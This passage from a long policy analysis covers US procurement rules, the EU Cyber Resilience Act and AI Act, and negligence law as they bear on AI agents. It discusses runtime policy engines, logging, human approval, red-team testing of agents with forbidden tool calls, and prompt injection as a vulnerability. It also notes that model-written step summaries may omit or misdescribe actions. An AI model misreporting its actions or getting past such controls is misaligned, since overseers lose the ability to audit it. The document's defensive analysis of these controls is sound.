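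The word "unproven" is fair. The burden was probably real, especially for a small vendor that had to trace every component before its chief executive would accept the legal risk of signing. But the memo gives no figures for the cost, so the burden, like the benefit, is unproven. Vought's other two arguments are weaker. M-22-18's omission of hardware was a reason to add a hardware rule, and agencies were free to exceed the minimum it set.

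The argument against withdrawal is that vendors lose a common standard. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that contractors must now track what each agency wants instead of relying on a single federal framework. A vendor with 20 agency customers could receive 20 different questionnaires in place of one form, even though the policy was meant to reduce paperwork. Other agencies may ask for nothing. Inside Government Contracts considers it uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies will write their own processes.

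Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and have a policy for judging whether it is secure. Under M-26-05 they may also demand:

- the old attestation form
- a current SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the live production system
- the practices in NIST's framework
- a list of hardware components, based on a CISA guide

The detail about cloud services is an improvement, since a list made from a test system can omit software that customers actually depend on.

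OMB created the requirement without a vote in Congress and removed it the same way. Biden's order had also called for a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rulebook, but the council that writes the FAR had not finished the clause when OMB withdrew the memos. Permanently removing such a clause would normally require a formal rulemaking with public comment.

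### GSA's clause for AI

While OMB was retreating from one purchasing rule, the General Services Administration (GSA) was drafting another. In March 2026 it circulated the draft, a clause for AI titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so its terms affect a large part of the federal market.

The draft clause applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it didn't define, and it banned all foreign AI components. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that the ban would exclude products containing open-source models, because a vendor often can't establish where all the contributors were located.

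GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare the two drafts, and the contractors' comments quote much of the second:

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common commercial product |
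| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of foreign control |
| Record of an agent's steps | A summary of intermediate steps and decision points | Some disclosure of intermediate steps |
| Other logs | Tools for recording all processing of government data | Automatic logs that contain no government data |
| After a security incident | Notice within 72 hours, logs kept for 90 days | The same |
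| Role of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Guides the vendor's documentation | Supplies the definitions of four supplier roles |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists those roles as the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the provider that delivers the finished product. The main contractor had to pass a separate set of duties to each. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish files that anyone can download, and they have no contract with most of the people who do. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

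GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before any formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers. The final text drops the four roles, and the duties now pass to subcontractors that handle government data.

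The final clause also treats open models more leniently. Contractors don't have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to models whose code, weights and training data are all public, or to other open-source components. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models, for which only the weights are public. Most well-known downloadable models are open-weight.

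GSA's proposed clause would also bring back attestation by letting a contractor show compliance partly through signed statements from its subcontractors, although OMB had dismissed a similar process as unproven eight months earlier. The contractors' association, by then renamed the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, doubts that vendors can get these statements. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it explains that major model providers use standard terms and don't sign separate assurances for each customer. It asked GSA to accept existing security certificates instead.

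Much of the public argument was about politics more than security, and agents' access to tools received much less attention. The title of *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) comes from procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's reaction to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation remained worried that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could mean almost anything.

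### What the clause requires of agents

The March draft had the strongest requirements for recording what an agent did. It required that the government be able to oversee the system and intervene. A system that used "agentic processes" also had to summarise the steps between input and output, explain which model it had chosen for each task, and cite its sources.

The Coalition for Government Procurement replied that language models can't reliably document their reasoning, and asked GSA to drop the requirement for step summaries. The objection is right about reasoning but not about actions, because the harness passes on every tool call and can record each one exactly. A summary written by the model may omit or misdescribe a step. GSA could have asked for the record of tool calls instead, which is easier to supply and more reliable.

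The June draft required logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". This protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate an agent. A log might show that the agent sent an email at 2:14 pm, but not its recipient or contents. Microsoft's toolkit logs complete inputs by default, so a contractor using that default would have broken the June rule. Following the rule could have made it hard for a contractor to supply the prompts and tool calls that SAFE wants members to preserve.

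The 90-day retention period may also be too short, since both drafts count it from the incident rather than its discovery. An agency that learned of a leak after four months might find that the contractor had already deleted the logs.

Neither draft's logging provisions would stop a harmful action. The March draft mentions "policy enforcement points", the places where a program applies access rules, but only as one option for separating the government's data from other customers' data. It doesn't require the vendor to check an agent's actions against rules before they happen.

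Another provision could have discouraged such checks. Both drafts barred a system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and both defined outputs to include actions. The Coalition for Government Procurement feared this would prohibit ordinary safety guardrails. On a literal reading, it could also prohibit a vendor's rule that stopped an agent from deleting records in bulk. A contractor could avoid the problem by having the agency approve the rules, which would make them the agency's own policy.

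The final clause gives the government some useful powers over agents. It can run automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's guardrails. According to Will, GSA also capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. That money would go to the agency, not to people whose data an agent had leaked.

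The clause normally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally. If a contractor's coding agent writes software for an agency, and the agency never uses the agent, the clause doesn't cover the agent unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Until January, the attestation form would at least have covered the environment where the contractor built the software, but now the agency has to ask for that assurance itself.

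### Defence contracts and NIST's agent initiative

In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write the framework into its contracting rules. The framework must address risks from staff and suppliers, tampering such as poisoned training data, and theft of models. It is meant to build on existing schemes, including NIST's security publications and the certification programme through which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. Congress also asked for a progress report by June 2026.

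Section 1513 is a statute, so a later administration can't cancel it with a memo, the way OMB cancelled M-22-18. But most of the risks it lists are attacks on an AI system, and an agent can do damage without being attacked. A contractor might protect a model's weights and still supply an agent that can read far more files than its task requires. The department could address this by including least privilege for agents in the framework.

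Other federal rules have been slow to address agents. As late as October 2026, no acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). GSA's clause sets terms for the AI that agencies buy, not for the decisions they let it make.

NIST is working on standards that federal purchasing rules could cite. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and represent the United States in international bodies, fostering open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity.

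The second is unusual because it treats the upkeep of open-source protocols as a public concern. The National Science Foundation is a partner, and grants for maintainers would address a weakness that xz and Ingress NGINX exposed. But the announcement includes no funding commitment and doesn't name a protocol. It also gives NIST no power over maintainers' decisions, so NIST could recommend that MCP make authorisation compulsory but couldn't require it.

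NIST used the initiative's early publications mostly to gather views. Alongside the request for information on agent security, it issued a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission to act. The paper listed MCP and OAuth among the standards that a practical trial might use. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular industries. A separate NIST project, proposed in August 2025, would adapt the SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI, with one version for single agents and another for groups of them. Federal agencies already have to follow that catalogue, so this project could affect their AI agents sooner than a new standard would.

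NIST describes the initiative as support for industry-led standards, and it imposes no requirements on companies. The development framework was also voluntary at first, but OMB made it a condition of sale seven months after NIST published version 1.1. A guideline for agents could become binding, and later stop being binding, just as quickly.

### A specimen requirement for an agent

An agency doesn't have to wait for NIST before putting a requirement in a contract. Suppose it is buying an agent that answers questions about benefit claims and can issue small payments. The contract could include these terms:

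1. Before any tool runs, a program separate from the language model compares the call with written rules that the agency has approved. The program blocks every call that no rule permits.
2. The rules limit daily totals as well as single calls, including the number and value of payments.
3. If the program stops, loses its rules or cannot reach a decision, no call runs.
4. For actions on the agency's list of sensitive operations, an official must approve the call after seeing the tool and its exact inputs. If the official does not answer in time, the call does not run.
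5. The contractor records each call, the rule applied, the decision and the result that the outside system reports. It encrypts personal data in the record and gives the agency a key. It keeps the record for at least a year, with a copy where neither the agent nor its operator can alter it.
6. Before launch, and after any change to the model, tools or rules, a tester chosen by the agency submits 300 forbidden calls directly to the program and gives the agent 100 ordinary tasks. The contractor has not seen either set. The agent passes if no forbidden call runs and it completes at least 95 of the tasks. The tester also tries to reach each tool without going through the program, then removes the rules and confirms that every call stops.
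7. If the agent fails the test, or a forbidden call runs in service, the contractor cuts off the agent's access to tools within an hour and notifies the agency within 72 hours. The agency stops paying for the agent until it passes again.

The tester submits the forbidden calls directly because a model might refuse a malicious request on its own, which would leave the program behind it untested. The ordinary tasks prevent a contractor from passing with an agent that blocks everything.

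The number of calls determines how much a perfect score is worth. Microsoft's 45 prompts could not rule out a true failure rate of about 6%. With 300 calls, the same calculation gives just under 1%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

Attackers will look for calls that the test left out, so an agency that lets an AI agent make large payments would want a larger test, written by people skilled at breaking such systems.

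Agencies that buy through GSA may already be allowed to run part of this test. The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for safety and for "other factors determined by the Government", which could include forbidden tool calls. The March draft also allowed the government to withhold its test data, which would keep a contractor from writing rules to fit the test.

These terms protect the agency better than they protect the public. A claimant whose payment the AI agent wrongly blocks isn't a party to the contract and would have to appeal to the agency or go to court.

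### Why naming a product would be weaker

A contracting officer could write a one-line requirement such as "the contractor shall install Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit". A contractor could comply by installing the toolkit without loading any rules, and the toolkit would then block nothing.

The product would also change during the contract. Microsoft reorganised the toolkit's packages within about two months of its release, so a contract that named one of the old packages would soon have needed an amendment, as the Defense Department's Kubernetes guide did. The specimen's first term would still apply after such a change because it doesn't depend on a program's name or maker.

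Requiring the toolkit by name would also give Microsoft a captive market and shut out other designs, such as CaMeL, that can block some attacks Microsoft's engine would miss. For this reason, federal purchasing rules generally require an agency to justify a brand-name requirement.

Naming a product has one practical advantage, because anyone can check for it. A contracting officer can confirm in minutes that the toolkit is present, while the specimen's test takes skilled people several days, and many agencies don't have such people. Agencies could share the work by maintaining a common set of test calls, with a public part for vendors to practise on and a secret part for the real test. The Kubernetes conformance suite is a precedent for the public part.

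Open-source tools would still be a cheap way to meet some of the terms of such a contract. A contractor could meet much of the first and fourth terms with Microsoft's toolkit in strict mode, but would have to add its own running totals for the second and confirmation from the payment system for the fifth.

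## The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

EU product rules apply whoever the customer is, so they are harder to avoid than the US government's purchasing terms, which a vendor can escape by selling to private customers instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security duties for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems based on the risk of their use.

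The CRA has been in force since December 2024, but it applies in stages. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the rules on outside assessors apply from 11 June 2026, the reporting rules from 11 September 2026, and everything else from 11 December 2027. Most of the duties are still a year away, so nobody can yet measure their effect.

### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

Article 3(13) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, meet the security requirements in the Act's first annex, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which lets the product circulate freely in the EU. Most manufacturers may assess their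 own products' compliance, but national authorities can demand the evidence. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The annex requires a secure default configuration, so a company that sold an agent with an empty policy file would have trouble complying. It also requires the product to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, but it doesn't specify a tool for meeting either requirement.

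The Act also created a legal role, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as the Linux Foundation. A steward gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Article 24 requires stewards to write and follow a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report certain exploited flaws and incidents. Stewards may not use the CE mark, and Article 64 exempts them from fines.

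Someone who contributes code to a project that is not under their responsibility has no obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission explained the phrase "under their responsibility" in guidance of July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and controls its releases. The Act also does not apply to an individual maintainer who gives the software away, or to a download site such as PyPI, as long as it only hosts packages.

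### Components, flaws and reports

Unpaid maintainers can be exempt because the Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the components they build into their products. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on every third-party component, including free ones. The preamble suggests looking for a CE mark, checking the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. OpenSSF's Scorecard could help with some of these checks.

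The manufacturer must also draw up an SBOM, but it only has to list top-level dependencies. LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of another package, so a minimal SBOM could leave it out.

Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell the maintainer, repair its own product and share any fix it has written. Maintainers who already receive more reports than they can read would welcome the fixes. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026), the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes a change that lets manufacturers send fixes through a project's existing channels.

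Reporting to the authorities under Article 14 has been compulsory since September:

| Deadline | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning, stating whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Nature of the flaw and the attack, steps users can take | Nature of the incident, first assessment, steps users can take |
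| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national response teams. The platform was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

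These duties cover products already on the market. LiteLLM's second malicious release, version 1.107.0, came out on 21 October 2026, after the reporting duty had begun. A company that had shipped it inside a product sold in the EU would have had 24 hours from finding out to send an early warning, because Article 14(5) counts the introduction of malicious code as a severe incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act's definitions are harder to apply to agents. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include prompt injection. Its annex forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but no known defence stops every prompt injection. Under Article 3(41), a vulnerability is exploitable if attackers could use it in practice, so a seller would have to argue that the controls around the model prevent this. That gives sellers a legal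 reason to install controls such as a policy engine.

When an agent pulls a whole family's records to process one claim, no attacker is involved, so there is no actively exploited vulnerability to report. The access might count as a severe incident if it shows that the product can't protect sensitive data, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

Anyone may also voluntarily report flaws, incidents and near misses under Article 15. Under Article 17(4), reporting does not by itself increase liability, a protection that the SAFE draft lacks. However, OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the platform did not accept voluntary reports at launch.

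### An agent built on a free policy engine

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells an agent that pays invoices. Customers install it on their own computers. Before each payment, the agent consults a policy engine that a foundation hosts and gives away. A volunteer wrote the part of the engine that reads the rules.

| Party | What it owes | Source in the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Risk assessment, due diligence on the engine, secure defaults, SBOM, CE mark, updates, reports | Articles 13 and 14, Annex I |
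| The foundation | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reports | Article 24 |
| The volunteer | Nothing | Recital 18 |

At 9 am on Monday 10 January, the company learns that attackers are using a flaw in the volunteer's code to get payments past the engine. It must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday, send a fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday, and tell the affected customers. It repairs its own copy of the engine and sends the repair to the foundation. If it releases the update on Friday, its final report is due on 28 January.

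The foundation must also report the exploited flaw, but only to the extent that it is involved in developing the engine. A foundation that just provides a website and a bank account might not have to report anything. The company will probably send the volunteer an urgent email, which she may ignore, but the company still has to repair its product.

If the volunteer starts a business and charges for the engine, the business takes on all the duties of a manufacturer. The agent company could then check the engine for a CE mark, which makes due diligence easier, but it would still be responsible for its own product. If the business also offers a free edition with nearly the same code, it has only a steward's duties for that edition, according to Orrick. An individual who offered both editions would have no duties for the free one.

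It is less clear whether selling support makes free software a commercial product. Under the Commission's guidance, it does not if the support is optional and offered separately. But Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act lists charging more for technical support than it costs to provide as a possible sign of commercial activity. The guidance is not binding, so a maintainer who lives on support contracts depends on authorities and courts following it.

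The engine's classification could also matter, because firewalls, intrusion-prevention systems and container runtimes are on a list of important products that normally need an outside assessment. A policy engine sold as intrusion prevention might belong on that list, as might a commercial version of the isolation software gVisor. Article 32(5) lets sellers of open-source products on the list assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation. This favours open code, since a closed competitor would have to pay an assessor.

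The company could avoid most of this by moving the agent to a website. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the CRA covers apps that users install but not software that they only access remotely. If the company keeps an installed app that depends on the company's own server, the CRA covers the server too. It probably doesn't cover a model that the company rents from another firm's cloud. Other EU security rules apply to larger cloud providers, but the CRA leaves a large gap for hosted agents.

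The Cyber Resilience Act also doesn't cover a bank that builds an agent from open-source components for its own staff, because the bank doesn't supply a product to anyone else. Kubernetes certification doesn't cover the bank either, for much the same reason.

### How open-source groups changed the law

The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act exempted open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but it described commercial activity so loosely that it could have covered many non-profit projects. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned in April 2023 that it might become liable for products containing Python code, even if it had never earned any money from them. Other foundations signed open letters about the proposal.

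The final text addresses these complaints almost one by one. Under Recital 18, neither corporate funding nor regular releases make a project commercial, and non-profits that spend any surplus on their non-profit aims are exempt. Recital 20 protects package registries. The steward's role and the attestation scheme in Article 25 were also added to the proposal. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for a French free-software site that had warned about the law in 2022, Fermigier (2026) concludes that the law and the later guidance spare individual contributors and projects that make no money.

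Companies that depend on free components wanted many of the same changes, so the foundations were not solely responsible for them. OpenSSF, the Eclipse Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation remain involved as members of the Commission's expert group on the Act, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026).

### Compliance tools and compliance costs

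The CRA has prompted several organisations to publish free compliance aids. OpenSSF wrote a checklist for manufacturers, and the Linux Foundation published a one-page readiness summary for the projects it hosts. The day before reporting began, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU* (Loungou, 2026) announced EU-funded open-source tools that identify a product's components, help with vulnerabilities and prepare the paperwork. The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*, which the Eclipse Foundation funds, answers questions from maintainers, stewards and manufacturers and lists those the Commission has yet to settle.

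Developers made these tools because of the law, some with public money. This is good evidence that regulation creates work for community projects, though it shows more clearly that tools are being made than that they are being used. Comparing how many products have SBOMs or verified components before and after December 2027 would provide much stronger evidence. ENISA's SBOM survey gives an early hint of demand, since respondents mainly asked for guidance.

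Some of the work created by the Cyber Resilience Act falls on open-source maintainers whom the Act exempts. Every manufacturer that uses a component has to investigate it, and the easiest way is to send the maintainer a questionnaire. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, compares the duplicate requests to a "denial-of-service attack" on maintainers. Open-source groups hope that Article 25 will help, because it lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes. A project's developers, its users or another third party could have the software assessed once against the Act's requirements. Many manufacturers could then reuse the result, and some might pay for it.

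The groups want basic attestations to be free and optional. Keeping them optional may be difficult, because a manufacturer choosing between two similar engines would sensibly pick the one with the certificate, which would put pressure on the other engine's maintainer to get one too. In June the Commission was still waiting for a consultant's report on the attestation scheme, and in September Fermigier found no scheme in place.

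Smaller companies look poorly prepared. ENISA surveyed them in February and March 2026 and found that size predicted readiness most consistently, and that incident response and lifecycle management was the weakest area. The Commission published its guidance only on 27 July, about six weeks before reporting began. The guidance does contain 67 worked examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

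Open-source stewards have the most basic questions. Rybczynska's *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) points out that no law had defined the role before the Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the final guidance still doesn't exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support.

There has been confusion about when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers and gives no separate start date for them, while OpenSSF tells stewards that their duties begin in December 2027. OpenSSF's reading is better, because only Article 14 took effect early and the stewards' duty to report comes from Article 24. At the June meeting, members of the expert group were still asking whether stewards should use the reporting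 platform at all.

The Commission has also proposed an Open Source Maintenance Instrument for the EU's next long-term budget. If it stays in the final budget, it could pay for the kind of maintenance that xz and Ingress NGINX lacked. The CRA obliges manufacturers to share fixes but not to fund the people who maintain the software they use.

### What the AI Act requires of agents

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Coding agents and shops' refund agents normally aren't high-risk, but an agent that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits probably is.

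The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Microsoft cited the old deadline when it launched its toolkit in April, and the delay makes that reason to install it less urgent.

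Runtime controls could help with three of the duties:

| Duty | What a runtime control can supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of relevant events (Article 12) | A record of each call, rule and decision | Results in the outside world |
| Oversight by people who can intervene and stop the system (Article 14) | Holds for approval, a stop command | Approvers with enough time, training and authority |
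| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Limits on tools and inputs, which reduce the damage an attack can do | Wrong answers, poisoned training data, flaws in the control itself |

The company that supplies the system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is twice as long as the US government's draft clause required after an incident.

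Article 14 is the hardest to satisfy with software. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A supervisor as overloaded as the one in the refund example has a working approval button but exercises very little oversight. An auditor could check how often supervisors reject requests and how long they spend on each one.

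Manufacturers of high-risk AI systems covered by both laws have to show cybersecurity compliance only once. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a system that meets the CRA's requirements, and whose declaration of conformity shows this, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

The two laws do overlap on incident reporting. From the new dates, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Providers must report them even when no attacker is involved, so the reports may cover some of the agent failures that the CRA misses. As of June, the Commission was aiming to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the two laws fit together.

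Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a part for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs. Those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider therefore can't demand documents or technical help from the maintainers of an exempt component, and has to study the code itself or pay someone who knows it.

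### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

Phrases such as "appropriate level of cybersecurity" leave companies guessing. A harmonised standard spells out one way to comply. CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a training presentation from two of the European standards bodies, follows the route from the Commission's yearly priorities to a citation in the EU's Official Journal:

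1. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or the telecoms body ETSI for a standard that covers particular legal requirements.
2. Experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law.
4. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

From then on, authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it does not. A company may comply another way, but then it has to show that its product meets those requirements.

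The Commission requested the CRA standards in February 2025. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. IBF Solutions (2026) reports that EN 40000-1-1, a vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2, general principles for cyber resilience, passed the final vote in October. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. The Official Journal had cited no CRA standard by mid-September, and the Commission's November announcement doesn't mention a citation.

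The general principles can apply to an agent sold as a product, but the detailed standards cover categories such as browsers, password managers and routers, and agents aren't one of them. The Commission is preparing a second request for standards, covering products outside the listed categories, which would include most agents. Until those standards arrive, the seller of an ordinary agent can assess its own product but gets little help in proving that it did so properly.

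The AI Act's standards are late too. According to Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. The draft standards follow the Act's duties. One covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers cybersecurity. They would apply to a high-risk agent in the same way as to a program that ranks job applicants. No harmonised standard appears to deal specifically with tool calls, delegation between agents or the permissions an agent should have.

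### Can a community project become a harmonised standard?

A community project can't become a harmonised standard directly, because only the three European standardisation bodies can adopt one, but its developers can offer their work as a draft. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's SBOM format, is a partial precedent because it became an international ISO standard in 2021. For it to become a harmonised standard, a European body would still have to adopt it in response to a Commission request, and the Commission would have to cite it.

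The Commission could also adopt SPDX more directly. Article 13(24) lets it specify the format of SBOMs by regulation, taking account of international standards and best practice. It could name SPDX, the competing format CycloneDX, or both. Members of the expert group asked about such a regulation in June, but the minutes record no commitment to one.

A harmonised standard could instead refer to a community document. It might cite MCP's authorisation rules as one acceptable way to control an agent's access, or OWASP's list as a set of attacks to test. It would normally have to cite a fixed version, because the Commission can't approve text that doesn't exist yet. The first CRA standard came 21 months after the Commission's request. Four versions of MCP's authorisation rules came out in that time, so a standard that cited any of the first three would have been out of date when it was published.

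The Commission is also strict about which standards it approves. Makers of software for issuing digital certificates already follow a European standard, EN 319 411, written for the EU's law on electronic identification. The Commission judged it insufficient for the CRA and has no plans to harmonise it. If a formal European standard is insufficient because it was written for a different law, a threat list written to raise awareness would need extensive rewriting before anyone could test a product against it.

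Drafting standards also suits large companies better than volunteers. It takes years of meetings, and experts usually take part through a national body. Many standards cost money to read, although the EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised ones. Microsoft can assign an employee to a committee for two years, but a maintainer with a day job probably can't commit that much time. Foundations can send someone on their projects' behalf if their members will pay for it.

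Public buyers can cite some technical specifications in contracts without those specifications going through the full procedure. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation lets the Commission identify such specifications from other organisations, provided they come from an open process and have market acceptance, among other conditions. MCP might qualify. A ministry could then require an agent to support a named version of it, though this would not give the product any presumption of conformity.

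A policy engine itself is unlikely to qualify for any of these routes, because standards describe results and tests rather than particular programs. A future standard could require a check before every sensitive action, much like the specimen contract for the benefits agent. The engine's developers could then offer a free program that passes the test, which would give companies a legal reason to use it.

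## Safe-harbour laws, negligence and product liability

A court hearing a negligence claim can consider a security tool as soon as companies start using it, whereas a European standard takes years to write. Some legislatures have gone further and promised legal protection to companies that follow named frameworks.

### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American decision on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The day before, the weather bureau had broadcast morning and evening forecasts of increasing wind. Four other tows had taken shelter after the morning forecast, but these two tugs missed both because their radios did not work.

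The court found only one tug line that supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care but can't be the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could get no other way. The court held the tugs liable, along with the barges, which had been unfit for the voyage.

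A company that deploys an agent therefore can't defend itself just by showing that most of its competitors also lack a policy engine. But the decision is narrower than its most quoted line suggests. The court had no settled custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. Agent security is at a similar stage, but a court might be more reluctant to condemn a practice the whole industry followed.

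The claimants also had to show that working radios would have made a difference, and they could because one of the masters admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. Someone harmed by an agent would likewise have to show that a policy engine with sensible rules would have blocked the harmful call. This is easy to show for the $5,000 refund in the earlier example, but much harder for an attack that uses only permitted actions.

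The tugs did have radios, but these belonged to the masters personally, and the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. A deployer that installs Microsoft's toolkit without loading any rules is in much the same position and could expect as little credit for having the software.

### What a free control costs

Hand later put the reasoning into algebra. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called nearby tugs to pump out the water. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

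$$B < PL$$

The court decided that the barge's attendant should have been aboard during working hours, so the owner lost a third of its claim for the sinking. A company harmed by someone else's agent could similarly lose part of its compensation if it had neglected its own security.

A policy engine lowers the risk without removing it, so the fair comparison is between its cost and the harm it prevents. If $P_0$ is the yearly probability of harm without the engine and $P_1$ the probability with it, the test becomes

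$$B < (P_0 - P_1)L$$

Suppose two clinics use an agent that can read patients' records and send email. A leak would expose every record and cost each patient $150 on average. The engine would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%. All these figures are invented, including the costs below:

| Per year | Clinic with 20,000 patients | Clinic with 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $0 | $0 |
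| Writing and updating rules | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff time to check held emails | $8,000 | $800 |
| Storing logs | $2,000 | $500 |
| Delays and wrongly blocked emails | $4,000 | $400 |
| **Total cost** | **$24,000** | **$11,700** |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **$45,000** | **$4,500** |

On these numbers, the large clinic is negligent if it goes without the engine, but the small one is not. The licence is free for both, but the small clinic has to write nearly the same rules to protect a tenth as many people.

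If a foundation publishes tested rules for clinics that cost only $2,000 to adapt, the small clinic's total cost falls to $3,700. That is less than the harm avoided, so the clinic would now be negligent too. Open-source developers can therefore extend a legal duty to more companies by making a precaution cheaper, without any change in the law. Publishing ready-made rules may extend that duty further than publishing another engine would.

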